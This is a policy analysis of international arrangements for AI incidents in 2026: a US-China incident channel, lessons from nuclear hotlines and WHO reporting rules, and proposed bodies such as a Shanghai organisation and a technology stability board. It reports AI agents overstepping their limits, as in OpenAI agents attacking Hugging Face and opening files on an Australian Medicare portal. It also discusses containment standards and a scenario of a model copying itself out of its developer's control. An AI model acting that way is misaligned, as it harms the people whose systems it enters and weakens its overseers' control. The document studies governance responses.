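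Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, suggests that the IAEA's standard vocabulary for classifying nuclear incidents could also be useful for AI. It lets governments interpret a report without first negotiating what the words mean, but early reports can still be inaccurate. Japan first rated Fukushima at level 4 on the seven-level scale, then at 5, and only after a month at 7, the same as Chernobyl.

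### Twenty-four hours to report an outbreak

An AI incident is more like a disease outbreak than a reactor explosion, because at first nobody can be sure how serious it is. Under the International Health Regulations, which took effect in 2007, a government must tell the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of concluding that an event might become an international emergency. The government has to report an event that meets at least two of four criteria: its effects on health are serious, it is unusual or unexpected, it could spread across borders, or other countries might restrict travel or trade because of it.

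WHO staff continuously search the news and other public sources for possible health threats. When they find one, they can ask the government concerned to verify it without waiting for a report. The government must then send a first reply within 24 hours.

On 31 December 2019, WHO staff found a notice about a cluster of pneumonia cases on the website of the health authority in Wuhan, China. They asked the Chinese government about it on 1 January and received information on 3 January, later than the rules allowed. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus by then or within days, but the sequence became public only on 11 January. A senior Chinese expert confirmed on 20 January that the disease was spreading between people. A WHO committee met on 22 and 23 January but could not agree on whether the outbreak was an emergency, and WHO declared one on 30 January. An independent panel concluded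 in 2021 that WHO could have declared the emergency about a week earlier, and that many governments then wasted most of February.

The staff probably helped with detection, since they found the notice themselves. They could do much less about confirmation, because the patients and samples were in China and they needed the Chinese government's permission to see either. When they finally raised the alarm, they could not make other governments act on it.

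Governments also have reasons to report late. In November 2021 South African scientists identified the Omicron variant of Covid-19, and their government reported it promptly. Within days, many countries had banned flights from southern Africa. If a government reports a runaway AI agent, other countries might block its companies' products. Members of an AI arrangement could promise to explain any such restriction and to lift it by a fixed date, which would at least reduce what a government risks by reporting promptly.

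An AI body on the WHO's model is unlikely to appeal to the current American administration, which took the United States out of the WHO in January 2026.

### Lines between rivals

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode a long message from the Soviet leader. In June 1963, the two governments agreed to set up a direct teletype line, the hotline, which opened that August. They first used it in a crisis during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces mistakenly attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, President Lyndon Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that the American planes heading for the area were going to help the ship, not to join the war.

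If a developer lost control of an AI agent inside a rival government's network, the developer's own government would need to send a similar message. The hotline required no shared staff, and neither side gave up authority to have it.

In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of an accidental, unauthorised or otherwise unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear detonation. Including unexplained incidents was sensible because it meant neither country had to understand what had happened before giving a warning. A rule on AI incidents would need to cover unexplained incidents for the same reason.

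The United States and the Soviet Union handled slower disputes through the Standing Consultative Commission, which they set up in 1972 to deal with questions about their treaties on missiles and missile defence. Each government sent a commissioner and its own staff, and the two delegations met in private at least twice a year. American delegates complained that the Soviets seemed to be using an air-defence radar in forbidden tests, and the activity stopped. Soviet delegates complained about shelters that hid American missile silos from satellites, and the Americans eventually changed them. But when the United States found a large new radar near Krasnoyarsk in 1983, the commission could not settle the matter. The Soviet government admitted only in 1989 that the radar broke the treaty.

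The commission was good at confirmation and review when both governments preferred a quiet solution. Its work was also easier because satellites could photograph a radar. An American commissioner who complained about a Chinese AI agent would have little evidence to present without handing over records from the computers the agent had entered.

From 1988 the two governments also ran Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, one in Washington and one in Moscow. Each country's staff are on duty day and night and exchange messages in agreed formats, such as notices of missile launches and of weapons moved between bases. Under New START, a treaty that limited nuclear weapons from 2011, the centers exchanged more than 25,000 messages. Most of these messages stopped when Russia suspended its part in the treaty in 2023, but Russia said it would continue to announce ballistic missile launches under an older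 agreement. The routine matters as much as the equipment, because people who send messages every day know that the link works and that someone will read what they send.

In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to also use their nuclear risk reduction centres for serious cyber incidents. The Obama administration used them on 31 October 2016 to warn Russia against interfering in the American election. The message arrived without difficulty, but Russia continued to deny any interference. Such a channel lets a government quickly tell a rival what it believes, but does not force the rival to admit anything.

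A message can also reach a government but not the people who need it. In January 1995 Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket off Norway. The Norwegian government had told Russia weeks in advance, but nobody passed the notice on to the crews of Russia's early-warning radars. The crews thought the rocket might be an American missile, and an officer brought President Boris Yeltsin the case used to authorise a nuclear strike.

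### American and Chinese military lines

The record of crisis communication between Washington and Beijing is worse. An American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan island in April 2001, and for hours Chinese officials did not answer American diplomats' calls. The two defence ministries opened a telephone link in 2008. Kurt Campbell, then a senior White House official for Asia, said in 2021 that the few times Americans had used their hotline to China, it had rung in an empty room. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

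Chinese leaders have also used the lines to show displeasure. When Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, they cancelled several military talks, including the maritime safety meetings that the two countries had held since 1998. In November 2023, they agreed to restore the contacts.

Part of the explanation is that Chinese officials see crisis lines differently. They have argued that the lines encourage American forces to take more risks close to China's coast by making those risks seem safer. China also leaves important decisions to a few leaders, so the officer who answers the phone may not have permission to say anything. The second reason applies just as much to AI, but the first may be weaker, because the runaway agents that made news in 2026 were American and China would have been the one asking for an explanation.

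Military contacts between China and the US were going fairly well in late 2026. According to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), a working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and the maritime safety talks followed later that month.

A closer, though not encouraging, precedent for the AI line is the cyber dialogue that Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed on in September 2015. It was supposed to meet twice a year, with a hotline for urgent problems. It met three times before the next administration replaced it with a different dialogue, which met once, in October 2017.

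### The incident channel of September 2026

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng met on 20 September 2026 and agreed to set up a formal AI dialogue with an "incident line". Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two sides would then discuss protocols so that they could agree on the leading dangers, such as uncontrollable agents or non-state hackers (*US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*).

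The White House announced the agreement on 25 September, after Xi's visit to Washington, and China's State Council followed a day later. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which are almost the same in substance. The two governments agreed to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a bilateral channel for incidents. They also agreed to speed up their work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

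The texts differ on what to call the technology. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said both leaders had agreed on the term "super intelligence". The Chinese text still calls it AI. The difference hardly matters in itself, but it suggests that the two governments may not easily agree on how to define an incident.

On 10 November, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the two sides also expected to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release, and that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that each side would use the channel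 to warn the other promptly of serious incidents involving its own models.

According to The Straits Times, the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November included promises of more cooperation on AI and an action plan for a stable relationship. Trump told reporters the next day that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what the guardrails would be, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. In September he had said he was reluctant to add guardrails.

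VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes the understanding on military AI that Bessent described afterwards. Neither government has said how it would work or how anyone would check it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The two presidents expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

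By late November, the public knew that the channel would exist and which side would send which warnings, but little else. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether an "incident" meant a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the channel.

Officials could define an incident without listing every kind by adapting the four questions from the health regulations. They would ask whether the effects are serious, whether the system's behaviour was unexpected, whether the same thing could happen in other countries, and whether another government might mistake it for an attack. Two yes answers would require a warning. An agent that read some foreign health statistics would get a no on the first question but a yes on at least the next two. A market crash caused by ordinary trading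 software might get a yes only on the first. Officials would still disagree about particular cases, but about fewer than if "serious" were their only criterion.

Staffing the channel is awkward because the officials who negotiated it work mainly on economic policy. The Treasury does not run America's response to cyberattacks, and Trump had recently replaced the White House cyber director after a series of technology outages. The risk reduction centre in Washington already has people on duty at all hours and long experience with structured messages, so it might be the easiest place to put the American end of the channel. China could use its national computer emergency centre if its staff were allowed to wake a senior official.

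EconoTimes found no public statement on what happens after an alert. Suppose the United States warns China that an American AI agent has entered a Chinese power company's network. China would want the agent's records, and the developer would want to protect its secrets. American officials might worry that China could learn from the records how to build a better agent. Unless the two governments have agreed beforehand on what the one giving the warning must hand over, they may spend the most important hours arguing about it.

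The rule that each side reports on its own models also leaves a gap, because the victim may be the first to notice an incident. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, wrote that if an agent got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it was unclear how one government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. The channel would be more useful if the victim could start the inquiry. Trust would remain a problem, especially since Bessent referred to "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks the day after the Shenzhen meeting, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

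In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that the US and Chinese governments need to be in the habit of talking before anything goes wrong. Their employer, the Institute for Security and Technology, has a project to build a crisis communications system, so they could be expected to value such systems, but the history of the risk reduction centres supports their argument. A line that carries routine messages every week, such as test notices or corrections to a contact list, is less likely to go unanswered in a crisis.

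### Eighty-four days

The Australian case shows that a fast channel may help little. An OpenAI agent opened files on an Australian Medicare portal on 18 June 2026. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event. The prime minister made the incident public 13 days later.

Public accounts do not establish which day in August OpenAI found out. If it was 1 August, detection took 44 days and the company then waited 40 days before telling Australia. If it was 31 August, detection took 74 days and the company waited ten. Either way, more than half of the delay passed before anyone who could have reported the incident knew about it.

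Meetings would not have shortened the delay. Officials from the AI institutes met in Seoul in July, and governments met in Geneva the same month for the UN's dialogue on AI, but OpenAI did not yet have the information to give them. A direct line between Washington and Canberra would have saved time only if the company had gone to the American government first. OpenAI went directly to Australia, so a rule requiring such warnings to go through Washington might have added a step.

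A duty to report within 24 hours of finding out would have helped more, cutting the 84 days to between 45 and 75.

A round-the-clock staff might have shortened the detection stage. After OpenAI's agents attacked another company in July, an international office could have asked every member government to check its own records for similar visits. If Australian officials had found the access by the end of July, they would have known about it after about six weeks instead of twelve. This assumes that the office received a good enough description of the agents' behaviour and that officials in Canberra thought to check a health statistics portal.

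The attack on Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models for developers around the world, lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably done it, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

| | Medicare portal | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
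| Event | 18 June | 11 to 13 July |
| Developer learns that its agents were involved | August | 20 July |
| Who tells whom first | OpenAI tells the Australian government, 10 September | Hugging Face tells the public, 16 July |
| From the start of the event to the developer's discovery | 44 to 74 days | 9 days |

The second case went much faster, seemingly mainly because the victim noticed the incident and reported it. International institutions played no part. A government that wants earlier warnings should probably start by monitoring its own systems better, which it can do without anyone else's consent.

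Both companies were American, so the four days between the disclosure and OpenAI's discovery caused no diplomatic trouble. If the victim had been a Chinese company that suspected an American attack, Chinese officials would have asked over the channel whether the United States was responsible. The truthful answer on 17 July would have been that nobody knew. A rival would find that hard to believe, but the American side could make it more credible by also promising to require its developers to search their records and saying when it would send its next message.

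Joint action was also relatively simple in both cases because OpenAI controlled its agents and could stop them. Nobody could do that for agents running on copies of an open-weight model. Governments would have to ask cloud companies and network operators in several countries to block the agents, and an office with an up-to-date list of contacts would save a lot of time.

The review took longer, with OpenAI publishing its report on 26 August, 46 days after the attack began. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood, published theirs the same day, but they needed OpenAI's cooperation. Another developer could refuse to cooperate, and neither a forum nor a secretariat could overrule it unless a government with authority over the company stepped in.

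### Who has to report, and to whom

All of these arrangements depend on developers reporting incidents to a government. Several laws now require this, but they set different deadlines and cover different events.

| Rule | Deadline after the developer finds out |
|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
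| California's law on frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours |

OpenAI would have met a 15-day deadline in the Medicare case if it learned of the access on 26 August or later, but it may not have been subject to one. California's law mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, and an agent opening statistical files is probably not serious enough to qualify. The European rules also concentrate on serious harm. Their deadlines start when the developer learns of an incident, so a company that searches its records slowly can report later. Requiring developers to keep agents' records and review them weekly might help foreign governments more than a shorter deadline would.

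These laws also require reports to go to the developer's regulator, not to the country where the harm occurred. In October 2026 the US government demanded reports too, but reports made only to the US do not help other affected countries, such as Australia. Governments still need a simple rule requiring any government that learns of an incident affecting another country to notify that country within a fixed time, as the nuclear convention does.

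Bessent prefers liability. He said in September that OpenAI's management, "not a bunch of agents", was responsible for the Hugging Face attack, and that AI companies could slow down whenever they wanted. Liability encourages developers to prevent incidents, but it also discourages them from looking for incidents or admitting them. Aviation regulators have dealt with this by waiving some penalties for people who promptly report mistakes, and AI regulators could do the same.

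The OECD has tried to make AI incident reports compatible. Its common reporting framework, published in February 2025, lists 29 items that a report can include, such as the date, the kind of harm and the system involved. Governments may adapt it to their own laws. If Australia and the United States both used it, their officials could quickly see that two reports described the same event. The framework is voluntary and sets no deadline, so it helps more with confirmation and review than with notification. The OECD also collects incidents from news reports. This resembles the WHO's searches, but it cannot find incidents that nobody has made public.

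The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August, and found that fewer than 30 per cent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. It also found clear weaknesses in emergency response and cross-border exercises. It calls for joint reporting and response across borders, which is interesting because most of its contributors come from Chinese companies and institutes, though one of the two leaders was a Cambridge researcher. Its definition of an incident requires some consequence, such as injury, property loss or a violation of rights. Under that definition, Chinese officials might not count an intrusion that did no damage, though an American or Australian official would probably want to hear about it.

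### Deciding what to do before it happens

Mengesha argues that all this effort still leaves a gap in planning for when prevention fails. The leading developers' safety policies set out what a company will do when its own model reaches a dangerous level of ability, but not what anyone else will do. In a crisis, the developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and governments would be discussing their responses for the first time. Each prepares too little because it pays for its own preparation while everyone shares the benefit.

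Some of the support comes from experiments on climate cooperation, in which players contribute money to keep the group from crossing a threshold beyond which they would all lose heavily. They often succeed when they know where the threshold is. When they are unsure, cooperation collapses, even among players who understand what is at stake, because nobody expects the others to pay. Mengesha thinks cooperation on AI has the same weakness, since governments and developers disagree about how much danger is too much. The players were not states, so the result is suggestive at best.

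Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry. An independent panel would write scenarios, such as a model copying itself out of its developer's control but then doing nothing obviously harmful. Developers, cloud companies, operators and government agencies would each file a plan listing what would trigger a response, what they would do and what resources they have set aside. A public authority would compare the plans for gaps and overlaps. It could reward good plans with lighter regulation or access to public computing power, and companies could post bonds that they would forfeit if they failed to act. This registry would collect plans before an incident, unlike the incident registry that some scientists have called for, which would record events after they happen.

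A government can take a bond from companies on its own territory, but no authority could take one from the United States or China, so plans between states would be promises without a bond behind them. A rival could also study the plans to learn how far it can go before anybody reacts. Mengesha allows for restricted access to the plans and suggests that openness about them may help a good deal even without legal commitments, which would suit an American government that rejects treaties on AI. But the proposal is untested, and companies have reason to stay vague, because a published trigger limits what their managers can do later.

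A smaller version could work over the US-Chinese channel. The two governments might agree, for example, to acknowledge a victim's first question within two hours, then have developers on both sides search and preserve their records, and send a second message within 24 hours even if it contains nothing new. Neither side would have to reveal when it would retaliate. They could rehearse the exchange twice a year with an invented incident and discuss what went wrong at meetings of the AI dialogue.

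Specialists seem to want this kind of preparation. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) asked more than 20 people from industry, government and research to rank ways of making AI more secure. Sharing information about incidents ranked second for importance, and frameworks for responding to incidents ranked third for value for money. Some of the study's researchers disclose that they work for companies that sell AI security services, and outside reviewers checked the work for bias. A national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems ranked first for importance. Many of the officials who would have to answer a Chinese warning will therefore also be preparing for a Chinese attack, and their instructions should list the details they may share without first asking a superior.

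## Proposed institutions and designs that combine the two forms

A communication channel between Washington and Beijing leaves out the other 191 UN members. Between July and early December 2026, governments, scientists and the UN secretary-general proposed at least six arrangements that would include more of them. Only one of the six has a founding agreement. Most sponsors have described what they want done but have not settled who would do it or pay for it.

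| Proposal | Who is in it | Staff | What it could do without asking members | Who pays | Who has stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 founding states | Headquarters in Shanghai, size unclear | Unclear | Unclear | United States |
| Finnish-Norwegian call | 20 countries and the European Commission at launch | Not addressed | Perhaps set standards and summon states | Not addressed | United States, China |
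| Canada's technology stability board | Nobody yet | Unclear | Perhaps evaluate models | Unclear | Not yet open to members |
| Scientists' containment body | Not yet founded | Unclear | Set containment standards, keep a registry | Unclear | The EU's technology chief thinks existing law is enough |
| Paris call | Six states and about ten companies at launch | None | Nothing | No common budget | United States, China, Google, Meta |
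| Guterres's UN framework | All UN members, if they agree | Unclear | Probably nothing | No firm pledges | No known American or Chinese commitment |

### China's organisation in Shanghai

Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization on 16 July 2026. It will be an independent intergovernmental organisation, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026) calls the agreement a treaty. The organisation's treaty and headquarters make it the only one of the six that looks like a formal organisation in Vabulas and Snidal's sense. The signatories included ten African and twelve Asian countries, along with Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela, according to The Straits Times' *Twenty-nine countries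 sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*.

These reports give the location and the broad aims of making AI beneficial, safe and fair, but not the staff size, budget or voting rules. So far, China has mostly offered help with development. Xi promised 5,000 training places over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026).

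The same article places the organisation outside the UN system, which is slightly awkward for a government that wants the UN at the centre of AI governance. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, did not seem to object. He attended the signing and told the conference the next day that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

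China is probably the only founder with developers near the frontier, so other members may suspect that the organisation's staff will serve China, its host, much as Romania suspected the Warsaw Pact's command of serving the Soviet Union. But if Chinese officials let the staff test Chinese models before release, the organisation would produce evidence that no Western institute can get. Its published aims do not commit Chinese officials to allow such testing.

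### Three requests for an institution

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) on 21 September 2026. In it, 22 leaders ask companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give qualified evaluators enough access. They ask governments to share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

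Støre compared this institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The IAEA has inspectors, but the text requires less, since an office could "enable verification" just by publishing a common method. This vagueness probably helped to attract signatures, but the signatories now include both leaders who want inspectors and leaders who want a small office.

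The power to convene is the most original part. Nobody had the authority to call a conference in July 1914, or the job of calling an extra AI summit in the summer of 2026. An institution with this power would need a defined threshold for using it and someone entitled to declare that a model had crossed it. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the leaders specified no thresholds.

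Five of the ten members of the AI institutes' network backed the appeal at launch: Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the EU, through the Commission's president. The other five, the United States, Britain, France, Japan and South Korea, did not. By late November, 32 states and the Commission had signed, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

Some critics consider calls for an institution a distraction. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, told cash.ch in *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. He said the EU and the American government could act now by enforcing existing law on AI and hacking. Enforcement would be faster, and governments can pursue it while they negotiate. But fining a company under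 EU or American law doesn't give a third country any warning that an AI agent has entered its systems.

Around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, made a narrower request on 13 October for a body that would set containment standards and keep a registry of serious security incidents. Containment means the precautions that keep a model under test from reaching other computers. Frontier models would at first be air-gapped, with no connection to outside networks, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. Developers would report every containment failure, and the body would eventually publish the reports, according to BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*.

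"Eventually" implies a staff. Somebody has to hold the reports while companies repair the flaws, and decide when publication is safe.

Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the letter and argues that the recent incidents mostly show bad engineering. The signatories partly agree, since their letter calls some of the incidents "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", according to *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*. If LeCun is right, the proposed body becomes easier to justify, because engineers can write a standard for isolating a computer and check whether a company follows it. It is much harder to write and check a standard for a model's intentions.

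Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said that the AI Act was enough to deal with rogue systems. That may be true inside Europe, but governments elsewhere have no role in enforcing it.

Canada's proposal is the most clearly modelled on an existing institution. Prime Minister Mark Carney wants a "technology stability board" similar to the Financial Stability Board, which he chaired from 2011 to 2018. His AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed the proposal with G7 colleagues on 22 September and said the board would evaluate models before release, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. On 3 December, days after an apparent attack on Canadian government systems, Solomon said the board was urgently needed but would not say whether it was going ahead, as Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026) reports.

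### Promises without an institution

President Emmanuel Macron of France instead recruited the companies. On 9 November, France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain agreed to the Paris call with ten AI companies (seven in another account of the launch), including OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies promised to permit some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when something goes wrong, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The signatories also plan a public collection of risk assessments in a standard format, so that readers can compare models.

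OpenAI's leaders wrote in 2023 that the world would probably need something like an IAEA for superintelligence. Their later signature in Paris commits them to much less, but has the practical advantage that a company can let foreign testers in even if its own government has signed nothing. However, that government can ask the company to stop, as the American government reportedly did in September over Britain's access.

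The Paris call has no timetable, penalties or staff. In Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor in Ottawa, had no objection to its contents but said it would never work "if there are no people to do the follow-ups". A shared register of assessments would need at least an editor, because without one companies will fill in the difficult parts differently or leave them blank.

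US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the video meeting, Arab48 reports, but neither the United States nor China signed. By late November, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, counted 17 states and 10 developers supporting the Paris call, while Macron counted 18 leaders and 11 developers.

Guterres wants a framework for managing AI risks that covers every country. He closed a summit in Barbados on 23 November by asking UN members to "begin discussions" on it, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Other reports say he asked governments to complete it within a year. Independent experts would test advanced models, and governments would report serious incidents across borders. The framework would link compatible national approaches rather than impose a single set of rules, according to Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der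 Geschichte der Menschheit“*. Gill said it was neither a treaty nor a regulation.

The summit produced no firm financial pledges. Guterres has separately proposed a fund of about $3 billion to help poorer countries build AI skills, but the closing declaration named no donors. He leaves office on 31 December, so his successor will have to decide how hard to push for the fund.

### A club or everyone

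A small club of states with frontier developers would consist mainly of the United States and China, the two governments least willing to show each other an unreleased model. This weakens the usual argument for such a club, which is that these states have the most to share and can better protect what they share in a small group. The groups that formed in 2026 mostly contain states that want access to models rather than states that control them, so being small did not give them anything to share.

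A club can try to make up for this by limiting access to its markets. Macron told the Barbados summit that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris call to get access to markets. The economist William Nordhaus made a similar proposal for climate policy in 2015, in which members would charge a tariff on imports from countries outside the club.

The arithmetic looks favourable at first. Suppose that independent testing costs a developer a share c of its annual profit, that it earns a share s of that profit in the club's markets, and that it sees a probability q of the club actually shutting it out for a year if it refuses. It should accept testing when

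c < q × s.

If testing costs 2 per cent of a developer's profit and the club provides 25 per cent, an 8 per cent chance of exclusion is enough to make the developer indifferent between accepting tests and refusing them. These figures are invented, and the formula leaves out the harm to club members and the risk of retaliation. A club that excludes the best model also deprives its own firms and hospitals of it, so the developer may not believe the threat. The developer's government can also retaliate. If the United States responded with tariffs, members would have to care more about testing than about their exports to keep the exclusion in place.

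Universal bodies, by contrast, have the advantage of broad participation. Representatives of 170 countries came to the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and Guterres said that 111 of those countries had never taken part in a debate on AI before (Donmez, 2026, *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*). Their presence makes it harder to dismiss the result as the preferences of a few rich countries.

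But it does not bring in the United States, the government whose consent matters most for testing. The UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reports that when the United States voted against the UN's scientific panel, its delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI the day after the Finnish-Norwegian appeal appeared.

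The panel can work without American approval because it reviews published research. A universal testing body would need that approval unless it tested only models that anyone can download.

Universal membership has a more obvious benefit for incident warnings, since an agent can do harm in any country, but membership alone is not enough. Gill cited World Bank figures showing that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six. A warning sent to a government without such a team may go unread. A universal body would therefore need money for training or for shared regional teams, and Guterres's fund or China's training places could make a real difference here.

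Annalena Baerbock, then president of the UN General Assembly, said in July that governments need not wait for all 193 members to agree before acting to protect children from AI. The same applies to testing, where a small group of governments can begin, provided it says from the start how others can join and which warnings it will send to everyone in the meantime.

### Would rival bodies divide governments more than rival forums?

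Governments can attend as many forums as they have diplomats to send. Kazakhstan helped found China's organisation, and its president praised the organisation's potential in Shanghai. Two months later he also signed the Finnish-Norwegian appeal, and so far he has not had to choose between the two.

A government that belongs to two rival forums might have to choose between them if both became standing bodies. A staff that holds dangerous test results will worry that a member of both bodies could pass them to the rival. Each staff would develop its own reporting forms, testing software and definition of an incident, and governments would be reluctant to abandon a system they had paid for. Rival staffs also need to justify their jobs, and one easy way is to argue that the other staff cannot be trusted.

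Development banks provide a more hopeful example. China opened the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in Beijing in 2016. The United States had opposed it and stayed out, but Britain and many other American allies joined. The new bank and the World Bank soon began to finance projects together, often under the World Bank's rules, although many people had expected the new bank to weaken those standards. Joint lending is easier than sharing secrets, though, because both banks want the same projects built.

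Oil is a closer match. The main exporters formed a standing organisation, OPEC, in 1960, and the main importers formed the International Energy Agency in 1974. Ministers from both groups did not start meeting regularly until 1991. A decade later, the two staffs and several other organisations began collecting oil statistics in a common format, and in 2003 a small secretariat for the ministers' meetings opened in Riyadh. So the rival bodies divided governments for roughly 17 years, but their staffs then made technical cooperation fairly easy.

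The same could happen with AI. If a body in Shanghai had one alert desk and a Western board had another, a single link between them would connect every member of both. Two forums without staff would have nobody to maintain such a link. Whether standing bodies divide governments more therefore depends mostly on whether members allow the two staffs to talk to each other. Members should decide this before either body holds secret information.

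### How a forum on finance became a board

Carney's model began as a meeting. After the Asian financial crisis of 1997 and 1998, the G7 finance ministers and central bank governors asked Hans Tietmeyer, head of Germany's central bank, how to spot trouble in the financial system earlier. He found that many bodies each watched one part of the system but none watched all of it. In 1999 the G7 created the Financial Stability Forum, which brought together finance ministries, central banks, regulators and international organisations. A handful of people organised its meetings from the Bank for International Settlements in Basel, an institution owned by central banks.

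The Financial Stability Forum did not prevent the 2008 crisis. Its members discussed weaknesses in the financial system but had not committed to fixing them, and China, India and Brazil were not members. At the London summit in April 2009, the G20 leaders replaced it with the Financial Stability Board.

| | Forum, 1999 | Board, from 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | The G7, then a few other financial centres | All G20 countries and several others |
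| Staff | A handful, in Basel | A few dozen, in the same place |
| Members' promises | To exchange information and discuss risks | To carry out agreed standards and let other members review them |
| Decisions | Consensus | Consensus |
| Legal force | None | None |

The main change was that members had to let their peers examine how well they kept their promises. They could accept this because they gave up little else. The Financial Stability Board's charter creates no legal rights or obligations, every member can block a decision, and each country decides whether to turn the standards into law. Member governments lend the Board much of its staff, and the Bank for International Settlements pays most of the cost, so no legislature has to vote on it every year. New members gained a seat, and the old ones needed China and India to join their effort to stop a global collapse. In 2013 the Board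 became an association under Swiss law, which let it sign contracts in its own name but gave it no authority over anyone.

The Financial Stability Board is most relevant to AI because the United States and China both belong to it. It is also a useful example of how to handle secrets. Since 2009, its staff and the International Monetary Fund have regularly briefed finance ministers on unlikely but very damaging risks. They do not publish the results, because a public warning about a country's banks could cause the panic it warns about.

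Critics of the Financial Stability Board make two main complaints. The first is that most countries are not members, yet banks and lenders often expect them to meet the Board's standards. The Board has since set up regional groups that include about 70 other countries and territories, but it only consults those governments and gives them no vote. The second complaint is that peer pressure fails in a crisis. Credit Suisse was on the Board's list of the most important banks, and regulators had spent a decade preparing plans to close such a bank safely. When it failed in March 2023, the Swiss government set the plan aside and arranged a sale to UBS over a weekend. The Board could review that decision afterwards but had no power to prevent it.

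An AI board would also lack much of the legal authority and agreed standards that the Financial Stability Board relies on. Bank regulators can demand a bank's records under national law, while most AI institutes have to ask companies for access. Specialised committees had written banking standards for decades before the board was created in 2009, but AI testers still disagree about method. Finding a host would also be difficult, because China does not belong to the OECD and the United States distrusts the UN. Switzerland would probably be acceptable to both countries, but others might have to fund the board.

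### An agency in nine months

The International Energy Agency is evidence against the common objection that an AI body would take too long to set up. Arab oil producers cut supplies in October 1973. The United States invited the main oil-importing countries to a conference in Washington in February 1974, and nine months later, in November, sixteen governments signed the agreement on emergency oil. They saved time by placing the agency inside the OECD, which already had a building and staff rules, and by applying the agreement before their parliaments had ratified it.

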